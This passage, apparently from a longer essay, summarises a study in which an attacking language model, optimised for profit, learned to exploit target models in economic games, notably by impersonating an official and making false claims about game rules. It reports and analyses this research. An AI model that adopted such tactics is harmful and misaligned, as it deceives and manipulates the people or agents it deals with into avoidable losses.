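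Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, selected an attacker's tactics by reward. Their program repeatedly varied the attacking language model's instructions and kept the versions that earned the most against a fixed target in four economic games. In a bargaining game, the attacker's average profit rose from a little over 20 to between 39 and 65, depending on the target. A deal was worth only 40 to the two players together, so several targets regularly accepted losses they could have avoided by refusing.

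Nobody told the attacker which tactics to use. The researchers label one group of its messages in an auction game "threat of penalty", but in their example the attacker poses as an official and falsely claims that the system will cancel bids above a certain level. This is a false warning about the rules, since the attacker doesn't threaten to do anything itself and has no power to cancel a bid. The examples from the other three games also rely on false claims about how the game works.

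The attacker had little opportunity in these games to learn a threat like A's. It could punish the other player by refusing a deal in the bargaining and trading games, or by withholding its contribution in the public-project game, but unlike A, it would also lose its own profit.
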